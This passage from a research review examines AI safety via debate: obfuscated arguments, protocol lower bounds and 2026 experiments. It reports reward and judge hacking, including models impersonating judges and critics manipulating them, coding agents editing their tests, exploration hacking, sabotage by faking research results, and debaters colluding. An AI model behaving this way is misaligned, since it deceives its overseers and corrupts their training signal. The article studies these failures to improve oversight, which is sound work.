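Bob works out how Alice's conclusion depends on her answers and then chooses at random, without assessing whether any of the answers are true. A short program could do this once somebody has written the argument in a form that makes the dependence explicit. The new protocol recommends this random choice, even though Barnes had said in 2021 that an opponent who can't locate the flaw does no better than chance.

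### Why no black-box protocol does much better

The proof of the limit compares two possible worlds. In the first, an argument has 1,024 steps that all have to hold, and people would accept every one. A checker, which stands for the judge and an honest Bob working together, sees the whole argument, can question Alice without limit, and can ask people about ten steps. At least one step must have a chance of at most 10 in 1,024 of being among those ten.

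Now suppose people would reject that one step, and nothing else changes. Alice's conclusion is now false, but the checker detects this less than 1% of the time, so it almost always gives the same verdict as before. To be right at least 90% of the time in both cases, it has to ask about at least 820 steps.

In the general version, ρᵈ replaces 1,024. With m questions, the checker's chances of accepting Alice's answer in the two worlds can differ by at most m/ρᵈ. For three rounds with a ρ of 4, a checker that is right 90% of the time needs at least 52 questions. The new protocol needs a number of debates close to this limit, so no other protocol could need far fewer.

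The limit applies to the total work, including each time Bob finds out what a person would say, and not just to the work people do. Doubly-efficient debate is therefore not a counterexample. It can settle a chain of 1,024 steps with a single human judgement, but Bob has to go through all the steps himself. A Bob who can make 1,024 checks can handle this chain, but he would struggle with a chain of a trillion steps.

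### Was the pessimism of 2020 justified?

Barnes and Christiano had concluded that people could trust only arguments in which random checks would find any flaw. The new theorem makes this condition precise by requiring ρᵈ to be small enough for someone to do that many checks. It is the strongest support so far for their view of long chains of reasoning. Changing only the rules about who picks the next subclaim cannot make such chains trustworthy.

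But the proof depends on treating every pattern of human answers as possible. In the second world, people accept 1,023 steps and reject the remaining one, and their other answers give no sign of it. People's real judgements are more closely related. The theorem requires every final question to be different, because if all 1,024 were the same, one answer would settle them all. Many long arguments fall between identical questions and unrelated ones. A proof with 1,024 steps may use the same twenty rules of inference repeatedly, so a person's verdict on one step is evidence about their verdict on others.

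In their work on avoiding debate, Chen and colleagues show how much such connections could help. If the black box's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a fairly simple formula, a judge with one AI system needs to consult the black box only once, however fragile the computation is. They see this as a first step towards protocols for any black box that a simple model could learn. Nobody has shown that human judgement follows a low-degree polynomial.

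Researchers also may not be able to borrow the classical methods, which extend a computation to a polynomial and then evaluate it at points that don't correspond to any real question. A person couldn't give an answer at those points. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body where Irving worked, believed that results about proof protocols matter for AI safety only if they hold for any black box. If so, the lower bound applies to every recursive protocol worth using. But that requirement may be too strict, in which case the most promising approach is to look for regularities in human judgement that the black box leaves out.

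Another possibility is to use what Bob knows. In the theorem, Bob can learn about a subclaim only by finding out what people would say. But a model trained on the same data as Alice may have its own opinion, or be able to tell that Alice couldn't know what she claims to know. The 2024 scheme in which a debater had to solve invented problems was an attempt to use such knowledge. Li and his co-authors list whether anyone can do this as an open question.

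### Does debate need a truthful AI system?

If a program can do Bob's job, one AI system may be enough for stable arguments. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) argue for dropping the second system in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. Like Chen and colleagues, they object that debate assumes one of the two systems is truthful, and add that people need oversight most when they can't trust any system.

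Their alternative is a form of cross-examination with a single AI system, the prover. The prover carries out a long computation that involves many human judgements and commits to an encoded record of it. The judge requests single entries rather than reading the whole record, and restores the prover to a saved state before each question. The judge uses some entries to check that the record is consistent, then compares a few of the recorded human judgements with what people actually say.

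This works if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. If changing a quarter of the answers can't alter the result, a false result requires more than a quarter of the recorded answers to be wrong. Eight random checks would miss every wrong answer less than one time in six, and repeating the procedure can make that risk as small as desired.

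Guan and colleagues tested the method on the handwritten digits from the 2018 debate experiment, with a judge of the same design. The computation showed this judge up to 67 million selections of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote. Verifying the result required consulting the judge only about 76 times, with less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result.

They acknowledge that a plain majority vote doesn't need a prover, because anyone could find the result by sampling about as many selections and counting. They also chose 50 images on which the vote was reasonably clear. So the experiment is good evidence about the resources the protocol needs, but it doesn't show that computations people care about are robust.

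The objection about truthfulness is only partly fair. Debate needs training to produce a Bob who exposes Alice's lies in order to win, whether or not he has an honest character. Its supporters acknowledge that they have to show that training does this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Irving helped write, sets out four claims that a developer would have to defend, and the first is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium.

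The objection does apply to doubly-efficient debate, where a false answer stands if the second debater stays silent. Two copies of one model might both have learned to do that. In the rewinding method, a lying prover has no partner that could help it by staying silent. The objection hardly affects the sensitivity protocol either, because developers can give Bob's part to a program they wrote themselves.

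Rewinding also has demanding assumptions, including that the judge can erase any notes the prover keeps. Robustness is similar to stability but stricter, because it treats all errors alike. The argument with 66 supporting papers and one critical subclaim has a ρ of only 4.9, but it isn't robust, because one error out of a hundred can reverse it.

Most importantly, the prover has to carry out the whole computation in steps that people could judge, as in doubly-efficient debate. Rewinding therefore reduces how much people have to trust AI systems, but it doesn't help when the version of an argument that people can check is too long to write out. If no system gives an honest proof, the judge rejects everything, which is safe but leaves people without an answer.

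### Can debaters learn from the verdicts?

All these protocols specify how a good debater should play and rely on training to produce one. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that this leaves out an essential part of the problem. They think AI systems are likely to surpass people mainly by learning facts about the world, as AlphaFold did with proteins, rather than by solving the hardest problems in PSPACE. A theory of debate should therefore explain what debaters can learn from a judge.

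In Lechner and colleagues' model, questions arrive one at a time. The first debater proposes a yes-or-no answer and argues for it, the second argues against it, and both see the judge's verdict. The debaters start with a list of ways the judge might decide but don't know which is right. Nobody tells them the correct answer. The researchers count how often the proposed answer is wrong.

The number of wrong answers depends on what the second debater aims for. Against a perfect opponent, it loses every round whatever it says, so if it only tries to do well in the worst case, all its strategies are equally good, including never challenging anything. Lechner and colleagues construct an example in which such a debater lets the first debater settle on a wrong answer, and on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong, however long training lasts. If the second debater instead tries to win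 every round that it could have won, the expected total number of wrong answers is at most 1.5.

They then give an example in which cooperating debaters learn and opposed ones may not. One question comes up repeatedly, and the judge's verdict on it always reveals the correct answer, whatever the debaters say. The other questions come up only once. On these, the first debater knows the answer but has to guess which of two arguments will survive a challenge, so it expects to lose half the time.

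Cooperating debaters give at most one wrong answer in this example, because they remember the verdict on the repeated question. Opposed debaters each try to limit how far they fall short in the worst case. For the first debater, the worst case is a long series of one-time questions, and it will lose half of those whatever it does. Guessing at random on the repeated question as well doesn't make that worst case any worse. But if the repeated question is the only one that comes up, half the answers are wrong.

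This result is weaker than the paper's summary, which describes learning as impossible for opposed debaters in such cases. A first debater that remembered the verdict would meet the same standard and make at most one mistake. The example shows that doing well in the worst case doesn't guarantee learning, but it doesn't show that competition prevents learning. Ordinary training rewards each win, so it would push the debater to remember the verdict.

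The example also doesn't show developers how to train debaters to cooperate. Lechner and colleagues define cooperation as a shared goal of giving few wrong answers, but in their model the people training the debaters can't see which answers are wrong. Rewarding agreement could teach two debaters to agree on a falsehood, as the 2018 paper had warned. The cooperative case is still useful for measuring how much anyone could learn from the verdicts.

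The results about mistaken judges are more worrying, because they hold even when the debaters cooperate. Suppose the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. If the answer is no, the judge always says no. If it is yes, exactly one of 40 arguments convinces the judge. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need 20 rounds to try them all. If they alternate between yes and no during the search, they give ten wrong answers.

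If the judge wrongly rejects the winning argument the first five times, the debaters have to try every argument six times before they can rule it out. This takes up to 120 rounds, and about 60 of their answers are wrong, about 50 of them because of the judge's five errors.

Lechner and colleagues prove that some problems always behave this way. If the debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, then k misjudged rounds can lead them to make on the order of d × k mistakes. They also give a strategy that makes at most 16 × d × k mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner sees the correct answer after every guess, and k false labels add roughly k mistakes in the long run. Debaters recover less easily because they see only the judge's reaction to the arguments they tried.

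The bound assumes that the judge errs at the worst possible moments. Random errors would do much less harm in the example with 40 arguments, since the judge would usually accept the winning argument the first or second time. But a human judge who consistently dislikes a certain kind of argument would reject it every time, which is close to the worst case.

### A judge with a consistent bias

In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Steiner asked about human judges who rate every gloomy claim as improbable. Irving answered that one can think of debate as a faster way to carry out a very large evaluation in which people could, in principle, follow every branch of the argument instead of letting the debaters choose one. Safety then requires that the full evaluation give safe results even when slightly disturbed, and that debate training lead to one of those results. A systematic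 bias can ruin the full evaluation even without debate. Irving added that some protocols may tolerate certain kinds of systematic error, which would make safety depend less on the evaluation itself.

The sensitivity protocol tolerates some bias, as the example with 99 papers shows. The theorem treats whatever people say about a final question as correct. Suppose 66 papers really do support Alice's claim, but people reject the gloomy ones regardless of quality. If ten of the 66 are gloomy, she can leave them out and claim 56. She still has a majority, but seven errors would overturn it instead of 17, so ρ rises from about 4 to 8 and her argument may exceed the limit. If 17 are gloomy, only 49 remain, and the protocol accurately reproduces people's bias by rewarding Alice for saying that most papers don't support the claim.

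Alice can't prepare for judging mistakes she can't predict. Suppose people misjudge 1% of final questions at random. An honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least once in 293 debates, so developers could no longer reject an answer after a single loss. They would have to judge it by how often she loses. With three rounds and a ρ of 4, this is feasible, because an honest Alice loses about 1% of debates and a lying one at least 2.5%. With ten rounds, human error causes ten thousand losses in a million debates, and a lie may add only about one more.

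## Do experiments with language models test the problem?

Only experiments, not theorems, can show how often a debater could build an obfuscated argument about a real question. By 2025 researchers had run many debates between language models, but Irving didn't think these had answered the question. In the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement of prover-estimator debate, he wrote that experiments since the original paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He thought that, as a result, too little empirical work had got into the details.

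Barnes agreed. She wanted informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate, and she wanted success to mean getting the right answer very reliably. If researchers only try to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin, they need a large number of debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving thought this high standard set Barnes's 2019 and 2020 experiments apart from some of the later ones.

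Two studies from October 2026 illustrate her point. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments in which each person judged one question. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Reading a debate raised the share of people who chose the correct statement from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser arguing for one side produced no gain. But more than four in ten people were still wrong after reading a debate, and Barnes's team had wanted fewer than one in ten.

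In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, fallacies or an early framing of the case to sway the reader. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers used only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI model, so tricks picked at random might work less well.

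Both studies measured what judges ended up believing. To detect obfuscation, researchers have to record what the honest debater believed about the conclusion, whether it could find the flaw in its opponent's argument, and whether more effort would have helped.

### Debates about hidden texts

The best-known experiments of 2024 measured how often a judge picked the right answer. Khan and colleagues had strong models debate questions about a story that a weaker judge couldn't read. Debate helped the judge, and it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. A Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton added tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters through self-play and found that judges became more accurate, as Carro and colleagues recount in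 their review of this work.

Some experiments hide the story from the judge but let the debaters read it, as the New York University trials with human debaters did. An honest debater can then look up the passage that contradicts a lie, so these experiments could succeed whether obfuscation is common or rare elsewhere.

### Training against a judge

Most of the 2026 experiments were about a different danger, judge hacking, in which training raises the scores a judge gives while the answers get no better or get worse. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, demonstrated it without debate. Wang trained small models on school mathematics problems, and their only reward was the approval of a judge model that had no answer key. In one pairing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Better judges were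 generally fooled less, but even the best one accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

Almost any opponent could have pointed out that the sum is 41. Preventing judge hacking, which exploits what the judge overlooks, won't necessarily help with obfuscated arguments, because their flaws are ones the opponent can't find.

Google DeepMind tested such a cure in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's verdicts as the reward.) The model wrote a solution in a role called Alice, then criticised it within a word limit in a role called Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of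 votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

In comparison runs without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as her reward kept rising. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without Bob. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because on a task without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

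This worked only because the researchers limited Bob's critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, he won almost every debate by writing at great length. In a post that shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed in these runs. They compare Bob's intended role to that of a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of guilt. They accept that he may lie, since users will see only Alice's first answer, but they were disappointed to find him writing in capitals about catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. They also worry that a length limit may prevent him from explaining a subtle flaw.

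If Alice gave a long, wrong solution to a hard problem, it might count as an obfuscated argument. But the judge ruled on the final answer and not on the reasoning, so Bob could win by deriving a different answer without finding her mistake. The judge could also solve about two-thirds of the problems alone, whereas in the debates that obfuscated arguments were designed for, the judge can neither solve the problem nor check the argument.

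The main measurements were accuracy, reward and how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key. At its best, the model trained with debate still got about a quarter of the validation problems wrong. These measurements can't show how many of those errors Bob knew about but couldn't locate. Accuracy would be the same whether it was almost none of them or almost all.

A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues came close to testing the problem. They used the answer key to train Bob in two ways. He learned to say accurately whether Alice's solution was right, but improved slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. So Bob seems able to recognise some wrong solutions without being able to persuade the judge that they are wrong. Obfuscated arguments would produce this gap, but so would a judge that responds too little or inconsistently to arguments, which Kenton and colleagues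 think is the likely cause. Checking whether Bob's failed critiques identified the real error would help show which explanation is right.

The researchers also tried instructing Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, sometimes mentioning the instruction in her solution, but training soon taught her to ignore it and solve the problems. Debate's proponents would want this to happen, but it also means that the experiment never produced a persistent, well-practised liar whose best arguments anyone could examine.

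A July 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, had a similar design and a less reassuring result. The model's solutions to mathematics problems became more accurate over training, and with a weak judge they improved more with a critic than without one. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last speech, when nobody could reply. Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference in results to the task, which the model could nearly always do before training unless the researchers restricted its reasoning.

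This kind of hacking makes it harder to learn about obfuscation. If a debater can win by using capital letters, training gives it no incentive to construct a thousand-step argument with one hidden flaw. If nobody notices obfuscated arguments in these runs, that may only mean that training found an easier way to win.

### Choosing the best of many arguments

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment, working with Pfau, tried a cheaper substitute in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model scored the results. The researchers could then imitate training by selecting the best of ten solutions, for example, or the most damaging of ten critiques. Their main experiments covered 28 questions in programming,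 grid puzzles and formal mathematical proof.

On the programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Giving the judge a critique removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the formal proofs, a critique also helped, but adding a rebuttal made results worse. Deeper debates therefore resisted judge hacking in some settings but not in others.

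Selecting the most damaging critiques, however, made no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones. This is a problem for debate, which is justified by having an opponent that tries its best. In contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't train along with Alice gave no advantage over having no critic. The two results may be compatible, because picking from ten critiques can only find ones the model already tends to write, while training can teach it new ones. Arcadia Alignment's researchers also say that their sample is too small to reveal a modest benefit.

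Two of the published transcripts bear on whether critics find real flaws. In the first, a program has to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, the program's formula gives 6. The winning critic claimed the right number was 4, and the judge agreed completely. The correct number is 5, because the first step from the centre always reaches a new neighbour, and each later round trip of two steps has an even chance of reaching the other one, so it takes two round trips on average. The critic had picked an input that exposes a real error in the program, but the judge reached the right verdict partly through a false calculation.

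In the second transcript, even the strongest critic couldn't prove that a wrong program was wrong. The program had to find the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine for a given workload. The critic rightly suspected that the search method could skip the cheapest mix. It tried an input, miscalculated some of the costs, and found that the program gave the right answer for that input. It then said only that the program might fail on a more complicated case.

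This resembles an obfuscated argument in that the critic has good grounds for doubt but can't point to the error. The error wasn't hard to find, though. Suppose the workload is 7 items, one kind of machine handles 4 items for $5, and the other handles 3 items for $2. The program's search gives a lowest cost of $7, although three of the cheaper machines do the job for $6. A critic that could run code would probably have found such a case in seconds. The researchers had also switched off the model's private reasoning to save money. They had forbidden the critic to concede, so its suspicion isn't evidence that it knew the program was wrong. The model that wrote the program was trying to solve the problem, not to hide a mistake.

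### When the judge is good enough to check

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked which judges benefit from a critic. In earlier experiments, Elasky and Nakasako had found that debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions. In the new design, a strong model proposes a solution, and a second copy of that model can either agree or disagree with it. A weaker model from the same developer then judges whether the solution is correct.

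The table combines the original experiments with the mathematics results that *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) added. The scores are macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly, even if most solutions are right.

| Task | Debater and judge | Debate | Proposer defends its answer alone | Judge sees only the answer |
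|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
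| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

The judge did clearly better with debate than with a lone proposer in the first five rows. In the fifth, though, the judge did just as well with no arguments at all, so the critic mostly offset the harm done by a persuasive proposer. In the last row, the judge did better without the debate.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge is capable enough to check what the critic says. Weaker judges tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. It is plausible that judges need a minimum level of ability, but the evidence comes from a handful of model pairs, and even a judge above that level relied heavily on the critic. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466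 when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges accepting what a better-informed critic says without checking it.

A judge that simply defers to the critic offers no protection against a critic with a reason to mislead, and no debater in this study had such a reason. The models weren't trained to win, and the critic was free to agree. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was less an adversarial debate than "a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accepted that their game wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial games. They also found that rebuttals added nothing and that nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. Obfuscated arguments depend on splitting claims over many rounds, so the study shows how useful a candid second opinion can be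 but doesn't test the harder problem of obfuscated arguments.

### Training a prover and an estimator

Only one of these experiments used a protocol designed to deal with obfuscation. Guan and Hou ran prover-estimator debates with small language models on multiple-choice questions about long passages. In this protocol, the estimator gives each subclaim a probability. They started with a one-billion-parameter model and later tried versions with three and eight billion. Larger models acted as the final judge and supplied the true labels for training. They trained the estimator after every batch of debates to make its probabilities match those labels, and the prover after every fifth batch to earn a higher reward.

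Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover hardly changed, and its average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample transcript from the three-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50% even though it could read the passage. The eight-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

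Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural and "not merely due to insufficient scale". They argue that an equilibrium may exist in theory even if ordinary training can't find it. That possibility is a gap in the case for the protocol, but their results don't show that it caused their models to fail. A prover that can't split a claim into relevant parts has no stable argument to offer, so it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The limitations they list include small models, shallow argument trees, noisy labels and no direct training in how to split claims. Any of these could stop a prover from learning, and Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the framework.

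The experiment also couldn't have shown whether the protocol resists obfuscation, because the researchers had no set of arguments with hidden flaws and didn't measure obfuscation. Their estimator could learn from true labels for the subclaims, whereas the theory is about subclaims that nobody involved can settle. The researchers recommend getting simpler training to work before testing obfuscation.

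### An experiment that would measure obfuscation

Irving said in 2025 that he and his colleagues hoped to build datasets that probe obfuscated arguments. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of its call for research, the UK's AISI asks for a set of questions on which a dishonest debater could successfully use such arguments. It also asks for a benchmark on research advice, where there may be no single verifiable answer.

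Pfau's proof-advice questions would serve both purposes. They are about textbook proofs that the debaters can see and the judge can't. Suppose the question is whether a book uses the mean value theorem, a standard result about slopes, to prove that a function whose slope is zero everywhere must be constant. The book does, but a dishonest debater denies it, presents a different, correct proof, and argues at length that a book of this kind would naturally use that one.

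These questions are useful because the honest debater has read the proof and knows that its opponent's conclusion is false, but may still be unable to say which of the opponent's claims about style, order and simplicity is mistaken. Obfuscated arguments arose this way in Barnes's physics debates, but here the researchers would have the answer in the book.

To measure obfuscation with these questions, researchers would have to train a debater to win with false answers and have it split its case into subclaims. Before each debate, both sides would privately state how likely the conclusion is to be true. Afterwards, both would name the subclaim they think is false, and mathematicians would use the book to identify the one that is actually false. An argument would count as obfuscated if both debaters are confident that the conclusion is wrong but, over repeated attempts, neither finds the false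 subclaim more often than chance, even with much more computing time.

The judges would need the training that Barnes asked for, because otherwise the dishonest debater would learn to impress them with jargon and never need an argument with a hidden flaw. Researchers should also show the judges long honest arguments, to test whether they reject everything complicated.

Such an experiment could be large enough to support a claim that obfuscation is rare. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments used 28 questions. If a well-trained liar failed on all 28, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. If it failed on all of 300 questions, the upper limit would be about 1%. Even then, the result would hold only for questions like those tested and for liars no better than the one the researchers trained. Mathematicians may also disagree about which proof is more natural, and where they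 do, there is no false subclaim to find.

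## How much do debate's backers rely on it now?

Debate's backers have had to decide how much to rely on the method before anyone has run such an experiment. In 2025 and 2026 the main backers were the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Irving was chief scientist; Google DeepMind; and Resolution, a non-profit that Irving and several AISI colleagues helped found in June 2026.

UK AISI's alignment team published its research agenda in May 2025 and chose to start with scalable oversight as a way to train honest systems. People could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm, and could let it do safety research without fearing sabotage. The team wanted an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that training reaches a stated standard if developers supply enough data, time and computing power. But it acknowledged that, because of obfuscated arguments, theory predicts that debate will not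 converge even to approximate honesty.

The team also thought it was important for some of its ideas not to depend on debate. It said so in reply to a commenter who didn't expect debate to work but welcomed the agenda anyway, because solving its subproblems would help other approaches too.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Marie Buhl, Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* to work out what a developer would have to show if it relied on debate. It is the most explicit account of what debate's backers would need to believe.

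The sketch describes a hypothetical AI agent, somewhat better than people, that does AI research inside a company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, which would have taken people a week or two. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

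| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does it rest on debate? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the debaters to play nearly as well as they can | A proof that good, affordable players exist, and assurance that the models aren't holding back | Yes | Nobody knows how to get that assurance |
| 2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases | A proof about the rules, and tests of human judges | Yes | Stability, and consistent human errors |
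| 3. The share stays small once the agent is in use | Continued training on the agent's real work | Yes, since debates supply the reward | Fails where a few mistakes can do great harm |
| 4. So few mistakes can't cause a disaster | Isolation of the datacentre, and analysis of what sabotage would take | Partly, since repeated debates also check the final paper | Slow, subtle sabotage |

The gap under claim 1 comes from exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a winning move during training so that training doesn't reinforce it. For instance, it might never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One proposed test freezes the prover, Alice, and keeps training the estimator, Bob. If Bob can't lower Alice's score much, she probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues were optimistic about this line of research but called the missing guarantee a major gap.

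Claim 4 depends on how many bad actions the agent takes in any one run. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The agent averages ten bad actions per run, and if its errors were random, fewer than one run in a million would contain 30. But an agent that could plan across runs might take no bad actions in two runs and 30 in the third, with the same average. The developers reset the datacentre to prevent this, though according to the sketch, copies of one system might still coordinate without communicating.

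### Where obfuscated arguments enter

Obfuscated arguments threaten Claim 2 most directly. Nobody can test this claim by checking the agent's answers, because debate is meant for answers that people can't check. The sketch instead compares debate with M, an imaginary evaluation in which a simulated human judge assesses the end of every branch of the argument. M would take far too much computation to run. A developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

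An obfuscated argument can make debate and M disagree, because M would check every step and find the flaw, while a debate that follows one path would usually miss it. The safety case therefore needs a proof that the debate rules prevent this. When the sketch came out, its authors expected that proof to come from prover-estimator debate, which they had not yet published.

Prover-estimator debate shifts the difficulty to M. Training only gets close to ideal play, so debate reproduces M with small errors, which means M has to be stable. Buhl and colleagues weren't sure how to support this condition and left the space for evidence blank. They hoped a later protocol might not need it. The lower bound from October 2026 has since ruled this out for protocols that treat human judgement as a black box and aim for correct answers. Their other idea, to aim only for honesty, is still open.

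The sketch treats instability as a limit on debate's usefulness rather than a danger, because the protocol would return no answer to an unstable question. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a later invitation for theorists to apply for grants, is less reassuring. It acknowledges that the current theorems guarantee nothing for problems with no perfect answer, and that "the debate could output anything". It also expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable point, which the newer sensitivity protocol can handle.

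The length of human-readable arguments also causes problems elsewhere in the sketch. Under claim 1, very large argument trees could make good play slow to learn. Under claim 2, M can't confirm what a model has learned from experience if no chain of steps supports it. Buhl and colleagues thought this especially plausible for research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running, which is a serious problem because the agent's whole job is research.

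Prover-estimator debate also brings back a problem that Barnes's team had fixed in 2019. It has no cross-examination, so a debater could again switch between meanings of a term, as with "the iceberg". AISI's call for research lists bringing back cross-examination among ten open problems with debate protocols.

Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They also thought the most dangerous superhuman systems would probably not meet the condition that a few mistakes do little harm. They hoped developers could use debate on earlier systems, in careful conditions, to do the safety research that later systems will need.

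*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique from outside the field, questions alignment safety cases in general. It compares them with those in older safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. It argues that AI researchers tend to produce theirs after development, to justify releasing a system. This objection applies less to the debate sketch, which prescribes how to train and house an agent that no one has built yet. But the sketch does start from a training method and then describe what would make it safe, while an engineer in aviation or nuclear power would more likely start from the hazards.

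### A smaller job at Google DeepMind

The sketch relies on debate for much less than the method's proponents once hoped. In 2018 Irving described how a system that played the debate game well might come to share human values, but the sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgements. Barnes and Christiano wanted people to be able to learn anything a model knows, whereas the sketch requires only that one agent, doing one kind of work in a sealed building, be right most of the time.

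Google DeepMind has given debate an even narrower role. Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team expect developers to use today's AI systems to grade the next ones during training, because people can't read millions of words of an agent's work for every attempt. In the post about their August 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues describe debate as a way to make those grades more accurate. People would write the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol, but they would no longer judge the answers.

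The team's main safety argument is that a critic can help keep a model from learning bad habits in training. For example, a coding agent may find that it can edit the tests it is supposed to pass. If it is rewarded for this often enough, it may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. A critic that catches the edits keeps training from rewarding them. The team considers this more important than using debate to train on special datasets about honesty or scheming.

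Debate can be useful for this purpose even if it never solves obfuscated arguments, since it only has to help the judge catch more mistakes than the judge would catch alone. But the team also suspects that a model trained hard enough against any fixed source of reward will find flaws in it. By the same reasoning, once a critic stops easy tricks from earning reward, training could start to favour arguments whose flaws the critic can't find.

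The team wants to start using debate with models that aren't yet misaligned enough to collude to fool the judge, and to keep them that way. It doesn't propose debate as a way to control models that may already be working against their developers, because two such models could collude. It plans further work on tasks that have no clear right answer and on ways to stop critics from manipulating the judge.

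### Nobody has given odds

None of debate's backers appears to have published a numerical probability that it will work. Buhl and colleagues wrote that a real safety case should preferably state its claims as probabilities, but they gave none for their own claims.

In two interviews in 2026, Irving discussed the prospects of AI safety methods without giving odds. In March, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, he said that current safety methods wouldn't get to "a lot of nines", meaning reliability such as 99.99%. The host asked whether that implied at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and Irving replied that as a civil servant he didn't give numbers. He had left the government by the time Tom Reed interviewed him for 80,000 Hours on 29 June. Reed asked him to bet on which alignment technique would work, and he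 named a combination of scalable oversight, research on the personalities that models acquire in training, and a better understanding of how models learn.

A year after he had helped to publish prover-estimator debate, he told Reed in that interview that "we don't have a good solution" to obfuscated arguments. He thought there was "a pretty good shot" that any method of scalable oversight, including amplification and methods in which a model critiques itself against written principles, would run into the problem once models are beyond reliable human supervision. He also said he hadn't fully understood the problem until a couple of years earlier.

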